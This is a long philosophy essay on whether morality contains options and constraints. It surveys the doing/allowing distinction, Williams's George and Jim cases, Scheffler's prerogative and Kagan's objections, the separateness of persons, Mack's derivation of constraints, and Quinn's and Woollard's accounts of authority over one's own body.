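According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan proposed in 1993 that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm only if he provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or has not yet begun to work. The doctor meets this condition and the enemy does not. But an executioner who pulls the lever under an innocent man may meet it too, if the trapdoor is his own and he has to go on lending it to keep the man alive. Samuel Rickless thinks that removing a protection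 against an existing threat always allows harm, and that malice distorts our view of the enemy. Quinn and Bennett count such removals as doing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a separate category and hold that we must sacrifice more to avoid them than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

Hard cases alone do not show that there is no line, since almost every useful distinction has them. A more serious worry is that our moral views may already affect where we draw it. Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported in 2008 that moral appraisals influence whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. If our belief that the enemy acts wrongly is part of why we say he kills the patient, we cannot then explain why he acts wrongly by saying that he kills. McMahan's proposal avoids this circle, because who provided the respirator is a separate question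 from whether it is wrong to switch it off. But then the moderate has to explain why the provider has a special freedom to withdraw it.

### Why should the line matter?

Even if someone found a line between doing and allowing harm that fits our judgements, Kagan would still ask why it matters morally. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, also found it hard to believe that how an agent helps to bring about an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself. If you refuse to kill one person to save two, an additional person loses all the good that the rest of their life would have contained, and the only consideration on the other side is how you acted on a single occasion.

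People sometimes answer that someone who allows harm merely lets nature take its course, as if he had not been there. Bennett called this a muddle, because "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is very different from "I had nothing to do with it". If you stood and watched someone drown, the drowning shows a great deal about how you behaved, whereas it would show nothing if you had never been there.

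Scheffler, whose own hybrid theories contain no constraints, argued in 2004 that we cannot do without some distinction of this kind. To hold yourself to a moral requirement is to accept responsibility for regulating your own conduct, which gives special importance to what you do. He also argued that a morality that required only that we make the best use of our causal opportunities would treat people as instruments for producing good outcomes. We do not treat people that way when we blame them, since whether they deserve blame does not depend on whether blaming them would do any good. Scheffler may be right about blame, but Jones also regulates his conduct, appallingly, when he decides to stand and watch, just as you can insult a man, as Rachels pointed out, by not shaking his hand. An extremist can accept special responsibility for her own conduct and count every decision not to help as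 part of it.

A better explanation might start with the victim. Kamm thinks that people have a stronger claim, against a given agent, to what they have independently of that agent's help, while Quinn and Woollard appeal to a person's authority over his own body. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) distinguishes listing the factors that make acts right or wrong from giving a foundation, such as a hypothetical contract, that explains why those factors matter. He would ideally want the foundation to explain also how the factors interact and which outweighs which. The moderate could then derive the 0.1 in the multiplicative rule. Kagan admits that hardly anyone has worked out a foundational theory in such detail, but the moderate can't dismiss the request, because she used the possibility of interaction to escape Rachels's argument.

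Her explanation must also concern what a person does now, not how many killings that person is responsible for in total, as a case from Nathan Hanna shows. This morning you put poison in a teapot, and unless you warn the man who is about to drink from it, you will have killed him. If you can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, it seems that you must warn him. But if you can reach him only by driving over an unconscious person, it seems that you may not do so, even if five people are about to drink the tea and you will otherwise have killed them all. Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify this pattern. He finds it mysterious that our present acts should have special importance, and he thinks it self-indulgent to care more about our own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's.

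## Do personal projects justify options, constraints or both?

One way to answer Persson is to appeal to the commitments people build their lives around, such as a marriage, a cause or a kind of work. Much of what people do expresses these commitments. If morality has to respect this, a moderate might be able to explain both why you need not leave your career for famine relief and why you should not kill one person to save several. Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of this idea in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart.

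### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His poor health limits the work he can do, his wife has to work to keep the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the job will then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

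Jim is on a botanical expedition when he wanders into the square of a small South American town, where soldiers are about to shoot twenty randomly chosen inhabitants to deter protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the captain will let the others go. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the prisoners are begging him to accept.

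A utilitarian will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and will think both answers obvious. Williams thought the first answer wrong and the second probably right, though not obviously so. He therefore used the cases not just as counterexamples but to attack the doctrine of *negative responsibility*, on which I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I bring about. If Jim accepts this doctrine, what he must do depends on the plans of the captain and of anyone else whose behaviour he can affect. Williams asked how a man could treat a project around which he had built his life as one satisfaction among others, and drop it because other people's projects had changed the utilitarian calculation. To demand this of him, Williams wrote, is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". By integrity he meant something like wholeness, the connection between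 what a person cares about most deeply and what he does.

The utilitarian's natural reply is that if George would be miserable in the laboratory, we should include his misery in the sum. Williams answered that George does not experience his reluctance as a mere unpleasant feeling, because it expresses his thought that accepting the job would be wrong. Once he regards it as a side effect to be weighed, he has already adopted the utilitarian's point of view. Williams also argued that a strict utilitarian should give such feelings no weight, since by utilitarian standards they rest on a mistake. A utilitarian who does count them must also count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a harmless minority, which might justify removing the minority.

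### Three complaints in one

Williams's cases combine three complaints about consequentialism: that it requires too much of people, that it misdescribes what they are responsible for, and that it recommends acts that are wrong.

The complaint about demands fits the cases badly. By any ordinary measure, George and his family are worse off if he refuses the job. Williams himself treated the limits of our apparently boundless duty to improve the world as a separate question. He thought that question needed an answer, but that the answer could not help with Jim, because hardly anyone would accept it if Jim said the prisoners were none of his business.

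The complaint about responsibility is closer to what Williams had in mind. If Jim refuses, twenty people will die, in some sense as a result of his refusal. But he will not have made Pedro shoot, and a captain who told him "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Williams based this on the distinction between my projects and someone else's, which he preferred to the distinction between acting and not acting. He thought the second distinction was important but too unclear to settle hard cases. His version avoids the puzzles about respirators and slugs, but it applies only where another person's plans help to produce the outcome. The surgeon's five patients are dying of disease, which is nobody's project, so the complaint doesn't explain why he may not kill his visitor. Nor does it clearly imply that Jim should refuse. If he shoots, the death will serve the captain's aim of frightening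 protesters, so if responsibility follows projects, much of it should fall on the captain.

The remaining complaint is that the act itself is wrong, and Thomas Hurka has remarked that George believes this about the job. George thinks it would be wrong to work at the laboratory. He does not see the job as a burden that he may accept or decline, as one might a life of famine relief. An option would leave him free to take the job, so he needs a constraint to capture his conviction.

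But George's integrity cannot be what makes the job wrong. If the research is wrong, it is also wrong for his rival, who would not betray his beliefs by doing it. Appealing to what George wants to achieve does not help either. If his project were simply to reduce the amount of weapons research, he should take the job, because he would do it less eagerly than his rival. His project requires him to refuse only if it is a project of taking no part himself. That project already has the structure of a constraint, and George adopted it because he thinks taking part is wrong, so the moderate still has to explain why it is wrong.

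Williams might not have minded leaving this question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on him reports that he thought our ethical life too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture. In 1973 he said that his remarks about integrity did not alone solve dilemmas like Jim's. He asked how far our objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed, and how much it matters that the people at risk are standing in front of us. A moderate who hopes to answer Kagan needs to say more than Williams does here.

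### Ground projects

In his 1976 essay "Persons, Character and Morality", Williams described *ground projects*, the commitments that give a person's life its meaning and give him a reason to go on living. He argued that it can be unreasonable to expect someone to give up, for the sake of the impartial good, the thing that gives him any interest in being in the world. He also discussed a man who can save either his wife or another person in danger, but not both. If the man has to reflect that she is his wife *and* that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many".

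The idea of ground projects explains why some sacrifices seem different in kind from paying a large bill, and why it is natural to treat such sacrifices as more than anyone can ask. A woman who lives for painting and gives it up loses more than something she could get elsewhere.

But ground projects cover only a small part of what moderates want to permit. Ordinary morality allows you to spend an evening watching television or $1,000 on a holiday, though hardly anyone lives for either. It also allows this to people who have no deep commitments. An endless series of small sacrifices would eventually destroy the large commitments too, but that justifies keeping only enough time and money to sustain them. For most well-off people, that is a good deal less than they keep.

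### The independence of the personal point of view

Scheffler thought that Williams's objection needed restating before it could count against utilitarianism in particular. If the trouble is that a person's projects are dispensable in principle, then the objection applies to all or almost all theories except egoism, because nearly all of them require you to drop a project when enough is at stake. For him, the problem was that people care about their own projects far more than the projects' impersonal value warrants, while consequentialism requires them to devote time and energy to those projects in strict proportion to that value. On this version, it makes no difference whether the demand arises from another person's plans, such as Pedro's, or from an earthquake.

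Scheffler still did not rest his case on integrity, because he saw that consequentialists had a good reply, which he took largely from Peter Railton. Consequentialism is a theory about which acts are right, and such a theory need not recommend that anyone believe it. If people would lead better and more integrated lives without believing it, then by its own standard most of them should not believe it, and people cannot be alienated by a requirement they have never heard of. Williams thought that a moral theory nobody ought to accept had no point. Scheffler answered on the consequentialist's behalf that whether a theory is true and whether people should believe it are different questions, as people assume when they debate whether to pursue research that might lead to new weapons. He left the dispute unresolved and looked for a reason to limit morality's demands that would hold whichever side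 was right.

Kagan sets out the resulting argument in four steps.

1. Each person has a point of view from which she cares about her own projects out of proportion to their impersonal weight. In this sense her point of view is independent of the impersonal one.
2. An adequate morality must take account of the nature of persons, so it cannot ignore this independence.
3. There are at least two rational ways to take account of it. The *maximization* strategy recognises that abandoning a project is a hardship, counts that hardship when ranking outcomes, and then requires the best outcome. The *liberation* strategy frees people, within limits, from having to do what is best.
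4. Liberation is at least as adequate a response as maximization. So there is a rationale for including an agent-centred prerogative.

Suppose that a violinist would lose 30 units of good by leaving her orchestra, including all the pain of giving up her music, and that her leaving would let two other people pursue plans worth 20 units each. The maximization strategy requires her to leave, since the others would gain 40 and her attachment is already counted in the 30. Scheffler noticed that she still gives her music more weight than it has in this sum. Under a prerogative with a multiplier of 2, she may count her loss as 60 and stay, although she may also leave.

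Scheffler meant this argument to show only that a prerogative expresses an intelligible attitude towards people. He allowed that the choice between the two strategies might depend on a person's ultimate moral attitudes, and that consequentialists have a good rationale of their own.

Kagan denied that Scheffler had shown even that personal projects justify options. He thought the maximization strategy rests on a reason that even people who reject consequentialism should accept, which is that people's lives go worse when they lose their projects. The liberation strategy responds to the same fact about people, but Kagan could find no reason for it. Even if having a personal point of view amounts to asking for special treatment, someone still has to explain why morality should allow it.

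Kagan added that the prerogative does not make the violinist's point of view independent. If her leaving would benefit enough people, she must go, however strongly she feels about her music. Only egoism would always let her act on her feelings, so Scheffler needs a reason for letting her do so sometimes but not always. Scheffler had conceded that nothing in his argument favours his prerogative over an egoist's, and he left the refutation of egoism for another occasion.

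A moderate can answer the second of these objections. She already accepts a standing reason to promote the good, and she can say that this reason limits the violinist's freedom, so the independence of the personal point of view doesn't have to supply its own limit. Kagan's complaint about the missing reason is harder to answer. Scheffler returned to it in later work on how morality fits human life, but there is a more direct way to supply that reason.

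### The value of commitments

One of the two repairs that Kagan sketched in 1984, which he called the positive argument in *The Limits of Morality*, appeals to the value of commitments. Friendship, marriage and devotion to an art are among the best things in human life, and they seem to require partiality. Someone who would desert a friend whenever he could do slightly more good elsewhere is a poor friend. So if everyone always did what was impartially best, these goods would disappear or survive only in a weaker form. This is a positive reason for morality to leave people some freedom from the impersonal standpoint.

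Scheffler argued that the value of people's plans could not support a prerogative, because value seems to be something to promote. If it is good that people carry out their plans, it is better that more of them do, so you should abandon yours whenever that would enable more people to carry out theirs. A marriage counsellor, for example, might be able to save three marriages by working such long hours that her own would fail. The value of marriage seems to be a reason for her to work those hours. Scheffler noted that, similarly, the badness of killing cannot explain constraints. To meet this objection, the positive argument needs the further claim that commitments have their value only if people are free to favour them, even at some loss of value overall.

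Kagan replied in 1989 that a demanding morality can accommodate the value of commitments. An extremist counts friendships among the things that make outcomes good, and she will often find that forming and looking after them is best. She denies only that their value entitles her to favour them when she could do more good otherwise. She does lose something good on those occasions, but she has already taken that loss into account.

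Railton's "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) explains how someone could live like this without becoming cold. His *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to leading the life that does the most good but does not make each decision by calculating. In his example, Juan and Linda are married and live in different cities. One week she sounds depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her, spending money that could have helped to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton allowed that the trip might be wrong. But Juan may still have the character he ought to have, because a man who could stay away might love less and do less good over his life.

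Railton's account is a convincing answer to the charge that consequentialists cannot love anyone. It is a less complete reply to the moderate, who thinks that Juan did nothing wrong. Railton explains why we should not want Juan to be different, and perhaps why we should not blame him, but on his account Juan was still required to act otherwise.

Elizabeth Ashford's 2000 argument is harder for the moderate to answer. She observed that any plausible morality will require people to set their commitments aside in an emergency, as Williams accepted. For example, you must miss your daughter's recital to pull a child out of a pond. But because there is so much extreme poverty alongside so much wealth, people in rich countries can always prevent emergencies of this kind. The conflict between integrity and morality is therefore mostly due to the state of the world, and a theory that ignored those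 emergencies would not be better just because it respected our projects.

I think the best reply is that a person's projects can survive one emergency but not an unending series of them. A father who misses one recital is still devoted to his daughter. If he misses all of them, for years, because there is always another child drowning in a pond, it is hard to say what his devotion consists in. This is a fair point, but a man could stay devoted to his daughter, his friends and work he loves while giving away most of his salary, which is roughly how Railton's sophisticated consequentialist would live. The positive argument therefore supports the freedom to have a few commitments and look after them, which is much less freedom than ordinary morality allows.

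### From declining to help to refusing to kill

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and personal projects justify some options, they may not justify constraints. Scheffler considered two arguments that they do. According to one, prohibitions keep people from becoming slaves of the impersonal standpoint. But a permission is enough for that. If Jim may refuse the captain's offer, he does not have to do whatever has the best outcome, and forbidding him to accept would not make him more independent.

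The other argument is that a morality fitted to the personal point of view should judge people by the nature of their acts, not by the effects. Scheffler objected that this wrongly assumes nobody can make the best outcome a personal project. Jim might be horrified that twenty people will die and want, out of compassion, to save as many as he can. A constraint would then prevent him from doing what he cares about most. If the aim is to give the personal point of view more room, a prerogative is better than a prohibition.

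Some projects also call for harming people. Scheffler mentions a sadist who earns his living by torturing political prisoners, and a mercenary who loves violence and works for the highest bidder. Such men can act in complete harmony with their values. Scheffler was unsure whether they have integrity, but he was sure that morality need not make room for their projects, and he expected his prerogative to exclude them. Kagan pointed out that it does not exclude any *kind* of project, so a sadist who enjoys his work enough may torture for the same reason that the nephew may kill his uncle. Scheffler's later no-harm prerogative forbids both, but only by adding a ban on harm that the sadist's attachment to his own projects does not support.

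A moderate can say that only decent projects generate options. This is sensible and probably what most people believe. But to apply this restriction she must already know which acts are indecent, so she cannot use projects to explain why killing and torture are wrong.

Appealing to projects also protects the agent, but a constraint against killing is supposed to protect the potential victim, whatever the agent cares about. If Jim may refuse to shoot because killing would violate his deepest commitments, the permission is his, and he can decide not to use it. Suppose that the surgeon has no qualms about taking his visitor's organs, and that saving patients is his ground project. Operating would then not threaten his integrity, and not operating might. The visitor would still have a complaint that doesn't depend on the surgeon's projects.

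## Does the separateness of persons ground both options and constraints?

The visitor can complain that the surgeon would take his life, and that the five patients' recovery would not make up for it. This complaint relies on what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the fact that people live different lives and so a gain to one does not cancel a loss to another. Someone who wants to keep her savings can make a similar complaint, because she would lose the money and a stranger would benefit. Perhaps, then, the moderate can defend both options and constraints by appealing to this fact.

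### Rawls, Nagel and Nozick

It is sensible to go to the dentist, because a little pain today spares you more pain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* uses this example to explain what critics dislike about utilitarianism, which weighs one person's losses against other people's gains in much the same way. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it extends the way a sensible person chooses for herself to a whole society.

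Nagel had made a similar complaint in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he said that utilitarians treat everyone's desires as if they belonged to "a mass person". He proposed another way to be impartial, which is to choose as if you were about to split into all the people your choice affects, with each successor leading only one of their lives. You would then care how each life went, not just about the total. Nagel thought you would choose principles like Rawls's, which give special attention to the worst off.

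Rawls and Nagel used the separateness of persons to argue about distribution, but Robert Nozick used it to argue for constraints. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others" and inferred that morality contains side constraints, which limit how we may pursue our goals. None of the three was trying to defend options, which permit us to do less good than we could.

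### Three readings

As a claim about compensation, the separateness of persons means that nobody else's gain makes up for your loss. This seems to support both constraints and options, since the visitor gets nothing in return for his organs and you get nothing in return for the $1,000 you give to famine relief. But the five patients get nothing in return for dying either, so someone suffers an uncompensated loss whatever the surgeon does. We could forbid only the losses he inflicts, but then we are relying on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A rule that nobody has to accept an uncompensated loss would permit too much. Pressing a button to save a stranger takes a little effort, and the stranger's survival does not compensate you for it, so you would be free not to press.

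Separateness can also mean that we may not use people for the benefit of others. This is close to Nozick's view, and it yields a constraint that covers the surgeon, who needs the visitor's body, and the dishonest fundraiser, who needs her donors' trust. But it does not cover the driver hurrying to hospital, because she does not use the man lying unconscious across the road. She would be glad if he were somewhere else. Moderates think she may not drive over him, so they need a wider constraint.

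A ban on using people does not produce options either. Heyd tried to derive them from such a ban, but Kagan could not see who would be treating you unjustly if you merely had a duty to give, since morality is not a person. The ban forbids anyone to cut the visitor open, but it does not settle whether he ought to volunteer. Muñoz, in *From Rights to Prerogatives*, agrees that the familiar kinds of rights cannot explain why we may decline to harm ourselves, and appeals instead to rights that people hold against themselves and can waive.

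On the remaining reading, each person has a life of her own to lead, and it is up to her what to do with it. This supports options directly. It also helps with a question of Taurek's, quoted at the front of the dissertation *What We Owe to Ourselves*. Suppose B can keep his arm and let C die, or lose his arm and save C. If B may keep his arm, why may a third party not choose the same outcome for them? A claim about compensation does not answer this, because C's survival does not compensate B for his arm, whoever makes the choice. If B has a life of his own to lead, the difference is that the arm is part of his life and not the third party's.

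*The Centrality of One's Own Life* (2018) similarly argues that a strong duty of impartial beneficence would make each of us subject to other people's wills, and that people with special authority over what they do also have the main responsibility for how well their own lives go. The argument is convincing when another person's plans dictate what you must do, as the captain's plans do for Jim, but less so for the child in the pond, who needs help whatever anybody wills.

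The same reading seems to support constraints. If it is for the visitor to decide what to do with his life, the surgeon is not entitled to decide for him. The moderate can say the same about the man in the road, although the driver does not need him for anything.

### Do consequentialists ignore the separateness of persons?

The utilitarian R. M. Hare was baffled by the accusation that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. In a passage that *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) quotes, he argued that concern for a person means seeking her good, so equal concern for everyone means giving equal weight to each person's interests, as utilitarians do. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, answers the related charge that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for happiness. You do not care which of two $20 notes you lose, because they matter to you only as money. But a utilitarian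 can care about each person separately, for that person's own sake, and still save the larger number when she cannot save everyone, just as a parent who can rescue only two of her three children does not think of the third as replaceable.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit identified an ambiguity in the objection. It could mean that benefits to other people do not *compensate* you for a burden, which is obviously true and which utilitarians accept. It could also mean that such benefits cannot morally *outweigh* your burden, a much stronger claim that utilitarians deny. Rawls's and Nozick's phrases make it easy to slide from one claim to the other. Moderates have reason to keep the two apart, because they believe that saving a stranger's life outweighs the loss of your shoes.

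Parfit also doubted that the boundary between people is as deep as the objection assumes. He thought that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memory and character, which can be stronger or weaker. If the unity of one life is less deep than we suppose, so is the division between two lives, and we might give less weight to principles of distribution. Adams (1989), in a critical notice of the book, quotes Parfit's summary that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal. But Parfit recognised that the argument could also have the opposite effect. If the boy at the dentist has only a loose connection to the man whose teeth he saves, perhaps even this familiar sacrifice needs the kind of justification we demand when one person bears a burden for another.

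David Brink's reply does not depend on any theory of personal identity. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that the separateness of persons is compatible with a utilitarianism that adds up benefits but gives priority to the worse-off. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, adds that separateness makes it a question when we may add up different people's interests, but does not settle it. This is a bigger problem for the moderate than it may appear. If we decide, because of separateness, to count a benefit to a starving family twice as much as the same benefit to a comfortable one, we change the ranking of outcomes, but the extremist will still require us to bring about the best one. Comfortable people will then probably have to give away more than before.

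Separateness is unlikely to support either options or constraints if it serves only as a reason against adding up gains and losses. But Hare, Parfit and Brink are all discussing how much each person's good should count. Someone who says that B has a life of his own to lead is making a claim about who may decide what happens to that life, and giving B's interests their full weight in the sum does not settle that question.

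### Mack's derivation

In *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), the libertarian Eric Mack argued that anyone who accepts options for Scheffler's reasons must also accept constraints. He meant this to defend the side constraints that he thought Nozick had never properly justified. Mack (2009) gives a shorter version of the argument in *Individualism and Libertarian Rights*.

Mack starts from the thought that it is rational for people to look after their own good. He explains this by the separate importance of each person's life, which he thinks guides different people in different ways. The importance of my life gives me the goal of making it go well. It does not give you that goal, but it restricts the means you may use in pursuing your own goals, because you may not treat me as a resource.

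Suppose Anna has healthy organs and four strangers will each die without one. Scheffler's prerogative lets her refuse to give up her life. But his original theory has no constraints, so an official who wants to bring about the best outcome may seize Anna and take the organs. If the official can't bear to do it, his own prerogative may excuse him, but then a colleague may be right to force him. Mack observes that Anna has gained very little if the people who sacrifice her have only to assure her that she had no duty to volunteer. The prerogative was meant to free her from the demands of the impersonal standpoint, but she is still subject to them.

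Scheffler was right that Jim needs only a permission to refuse, since he is the one who would have to do the killing. But Anna is the potential victim, and a permission of her own would not protect her from the official.

The difference that Kagan pointed out to Heyd also matters for Mack's argument. If being required to make a sacrifice is different from having others force it on you, then protection against one is not protection against the other. Mack therefore cannot say that the option entails the constraint, only that the same rationale supports both. Scheffler could answer that his rationale is narrower, because it concerns what morality may require of people who are deciding how to act, and what the official does to Anna is not something that morality requires of her. To resist this, Mack has to appeal to a broader concern with people directing their own lives. That is plausible,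 but it would support the constraint directly, without relying on the option.

Even if the derivation works, it protects people only when they have an option. Mack illustrates Scheffler's prerogative with a multiplier of 4, so Anna may refuse to give up her life if the net loss from refusing is no more than four lives. If her organs would save five people, the net loss is four and she may refuse. If they would save six, the net loss is five, so she must give up her life, and the derivation no longer forbids the official to take it. Most moderates would want to protect her even if her organs would save many more people.

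Raising the multiplier solves this problem but not a similar one about small sacrifices. If a pint of your blood is the only thing that will save a stranger's life, moderates who think that you must ruin your shoes for the child in the pond will probably think that you must give the blood. On that view, you have no option to refuse that a constraint could protect. Yet many of these moderates also believe that nobody may strap you down and take the blood.

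### The price of a complete liberation

Mack prefers a much stronger prerogative. He denies that an outcome can be good in a way that gives everybody a reason to promote it. He thinks all such reasons are relative to a person, so you may always put your own good first. In reply to the uncle case, he argues that the point of a prerogative is to let people devote *themselves*, not other people, to their own ends. If it also let them devote other people to those ends, and others had to respect every exercise of it, Anna would have a right to take a stranger's organs while the stranger had a right to keep them.

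The contradiction is real, but it arises only for someone who already accepts constraints. The nephew who kills his uncle is, in one sense, devoting his own energy to his own ends, and he does not put his uncle to work. Mack can say that the nephew imposes a loss on his uncle, whereas someone who keeps her money imposes no loss on the stranger she does not save. This reply is sensible, but it relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so the separateness of persons has not replaced that distinction.

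The strong prerogative helps with the paradox of constraints. If nobody has a reason to reduce the total number of people sacrificed, the official has no such reason to seize Anna to stop two other seizures. But the moderate cannot accept this solution, because it abolishes the standing reason to promote the good, and you would then have no duty to press the button that saves a stranger. Mack does limit property rights, so that the owner of a waterhole may sometimes have to let other people drink. But he grounds this limit in their right to use their own powers in the world, not in their need, so it does not help a stranger who is dying far away. On this version, Mack obtains both options and constraints but gives up compulsory aid.

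Mack also needs more than the claim that reasons are relative to persons, as he recognised in an earlier exchange. In *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints*, he admits that a man who believed that only his own happiness gave him a goal might conclude that he could treat other people however he liked. He also criticises Nagel's attempt to derive constraints from what is bad from the agent's own standpoint. Suppose that Brown could kill one bystander to stop White from killing two others. If the killing would be especially bad *for Brown*, that may explain why he is squeamish, but not why he would wrong the bystander. Mack is right about this, so he has to show that the bystander's importance restricts Brown. His evidence is largely the intuition that the most objectionable way to treat a person is as though his life had no importance of its own.

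### The person you do not help

This description fits neglecting a person as well as using her. Someone who walks past a drowning child treats her as though her life had no importance of its own. If her separate importance forbids you to push her in, the moderate has to explain why it doesn't equally require you to pull her out. *Resisting the Seductive Appeal of Consequentialism* describes how natural it is to go further and suspect that anyone who does less than the best has failed to appreciate that everyone matters equally.

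Considering people one at a time, without adding up their losses, protects Anna, since none of the four strangers stands to lose more than she does. But when you decide between a holiday and famine relief, each person your $1,000 would save stands to lose a life, so any one of them has more at stake than you have. Attention to separate individuals therefore makes ordinary options harder to defend, except where the sacrifice is enormous.

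The idea that people have their own lives to lead survives this objection better than the other two readings do. The stranger has his own life too, but it does not follow that he may decide how you spend your evenings. You can owe him help without having to live as he, or an impartial observer, would choose. This gives the moderate a reason for options that does not depend on the size of the loss and applies to people without ground projects.

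But the separateness of persons doesn't determine how wide those options are. She thinks you must ruin your shoes to save the child, so having your own life to lead does not entitle you to do whatever you like with it. When she says ten minutes at the pond is a fair demand and a whole career is not, she is again comparing what you would give up with what others would gain.

The case for constraints is stronger. If two thieves are about to steal two of your neighbours' cars, and you can stop them only by giving them a third neighbour's car, you still have no right to give it away, even though doing so would reduce the number of thefts. Likewise, two murderers' lack of any right to decide whether their victims live does not give the surgeon that right over his visitor. We can accept a limit on who may decide without adopting the goal of having fewer people exceed their authority. Kagan could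 still ask why anyone has that authority, since the separateness of persons does not by itself establish it. The comparison also leaves open what happens when the stakes rise, because most people would hand over the neighbour's car to save a life.

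## Does authority over one's own body and life ground both?

Philosophers who say that we each have our own life to lead often begin with the body. The fact that your kidneys are yours seems to explain both a constraint, that a surgeon may not take one without your consent, and an option, that you may refuse to give one. If it does, the moderate has a single ground for her whole position.

### Quinn's trapped man

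In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) used rights to argue that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A negative right is a right against interference by other people, and a positive right is a right to their help. Suppose rescuers can reach several dying people only by driving over a man trapped on the road. If his negative right is no stronger than the others' positive rights, the rescuers may kill him whenever the others would gain more than he would lose. He can object only when he would lose more, and then the balance of losses already forbids the killing. Quinn concluded that the man would have no real say, and that his body would seem "to belong to the human community".

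Quinn also argued that a person consists of his body and his mind, so denying him the main say over them would be a grave indignity, even if it left people better off overall. On this view the right lapses if the man agrees to the harm, because a rule that forbade others to hurt him even at his own request would protect him without giving him any authority.

This is a good argument for some constraint, but it doesn't explain why the constraint should be on doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frances Howard-Snyder's 2002 objection that we could also give people a say by making rights over the upper half of the body stronger than rights over the lower half. The surgeon's visitor would then have real authority over his heart, though not over his appendix. Nobody believes in such a rule, but Quinn's argument doesn't show what is wrong with it.

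Quinn's argument also does not establish options. Kamm pointed out that if something is your own, you are free to use it as well as to keep others off it. The trapped man could have full authority to stop the rescuers and still have a duty to wave them on, in which case he would have what Kagan called a thin right.

### Bob, Victor and the boulder

Woollard (2013) tries to fill both gaps. In *If This Is My Body*, she begins with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital at once, and Victor, who is trapped in the path of a boulder. She compares four things Bob might do.

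| What Bob does | Woollard's verdict |
|---|---|
| Pushes aside a boulder that blocks his road, and it rolls down onto Victor | Bob does harm |
| Drives on instead of using his car to stop a boulder rolling towards Victor | Bob allows harm |
| Drives his own parked car out of the rolling boulder's path | Bob allows harm |
| Drives Victor's parked car out of the rolling boulder's path | Bob does harm |

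Her explanation develops a suggestion of Philippa Foot's. To explain how Victor died in the first case, we describe a sequence in which Bob pushed the boulder, it rolled down the slope and it hit Victor. We don't mention that there was no wall in between, although a wall would have saved him. Woollard calls a fact *substantial* if it is fit to be a link in such a sequence. Facts about what happened are usually substantial, while facts about what was missing are usually background conditions. An agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if his behaviour is relevant only as a background condition.

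Someone can therefore allow harm by acting. When Bob drives his own car away, it matters to Victor only because it leaves nothing in the boulder's path. If the boulder had been too big for a car to stop, Bob's driving would have made no difference. In a similar case from McMahan, a man who needs costly surgery to avoid disfigurement grabs your wallet, and you chase him and take it back. Although you act energetically, you only allow his disfigurement.

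Victor's car is a different case because it belongs to Victor. Woollard counts the absence of a barrier as part of the sequence if the barrier was the victim's own, so Bob does harm by removing it, just as he would by taking someone's parachute before a jump. The same rule applies when an accountant is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save a distant village. If you stop him, you allow the villagers to die, but if the money were theirs, you would be harming them. On McMahan's test, you do harm if you withdraw help that already works without you. But Woollard imagines an account whose interest has fed the village for over a year with no effort from you, and holds that you still only allow harm if you close it, because the money is yours.

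Some cases have required adjustments to the account. In most guns, pulling the trigger only removes a catch that holds back a spring. The catch belongs to the gunman, so the account seems to imply that he merely allows his victim to die. Woollard replies that the catch is more than a barrier because it also creates the threat by keeping the spring under pressure. In her 2015 book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*, she adds that an absence can be a link in the sequence if it is contrary to what we normally take for granted, which is why someone who pumps the oxygen out of your bedroom kills you.

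A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Doing and Allowing Harm*, objects to this addition. Suppose almost everyone goes to church on Sundays, but one man never does. If his staying at home led to some harm, he might count as doing that harm, because his absence is contrary to what people take for granted. A ban on doing harm would then require him to go to church, which is the kind of demand on his time that Woollard wants to limit. The reviewer thinks her main argument survives, but it works only if her line between doing and allowing falls where other people's conduct really intrudes.

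### Two ways to intrude

Kamm compares two drivers who swerve into a tree. The first does it to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and so avoids imposing on him. The second does it to push away a tree that is about to fall on a pedestrian, and here the pedestrian's need imposes on the driver. Woollard calls the kind of imposition that the first driver avoids *causal imposition*. It occurs when a sequence of substantial facts runs from one person's behaviour to an effect on what belongs to another. If the second driver is required to help, she faces *normative imposition*, a requirement to use her body or belongings for someone else's sake.

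Woollard's main claim is that nothing belongs to you unless you have some protection both against others taking or using it and against being required to use it for others. Belonging, in her sense, requires less than legal ownership. A borrowed car belongs to you for the afternoon even though you cannot sell it. But it would not belong to you at all if anyone who needed it more could drive it away, or if you had to drive it wherever it would do most good. The lawyer A. M. Honoré listed the rights to exclusive control and to use among the central rights of ownership, and Woollard thinks that belonging requires both.

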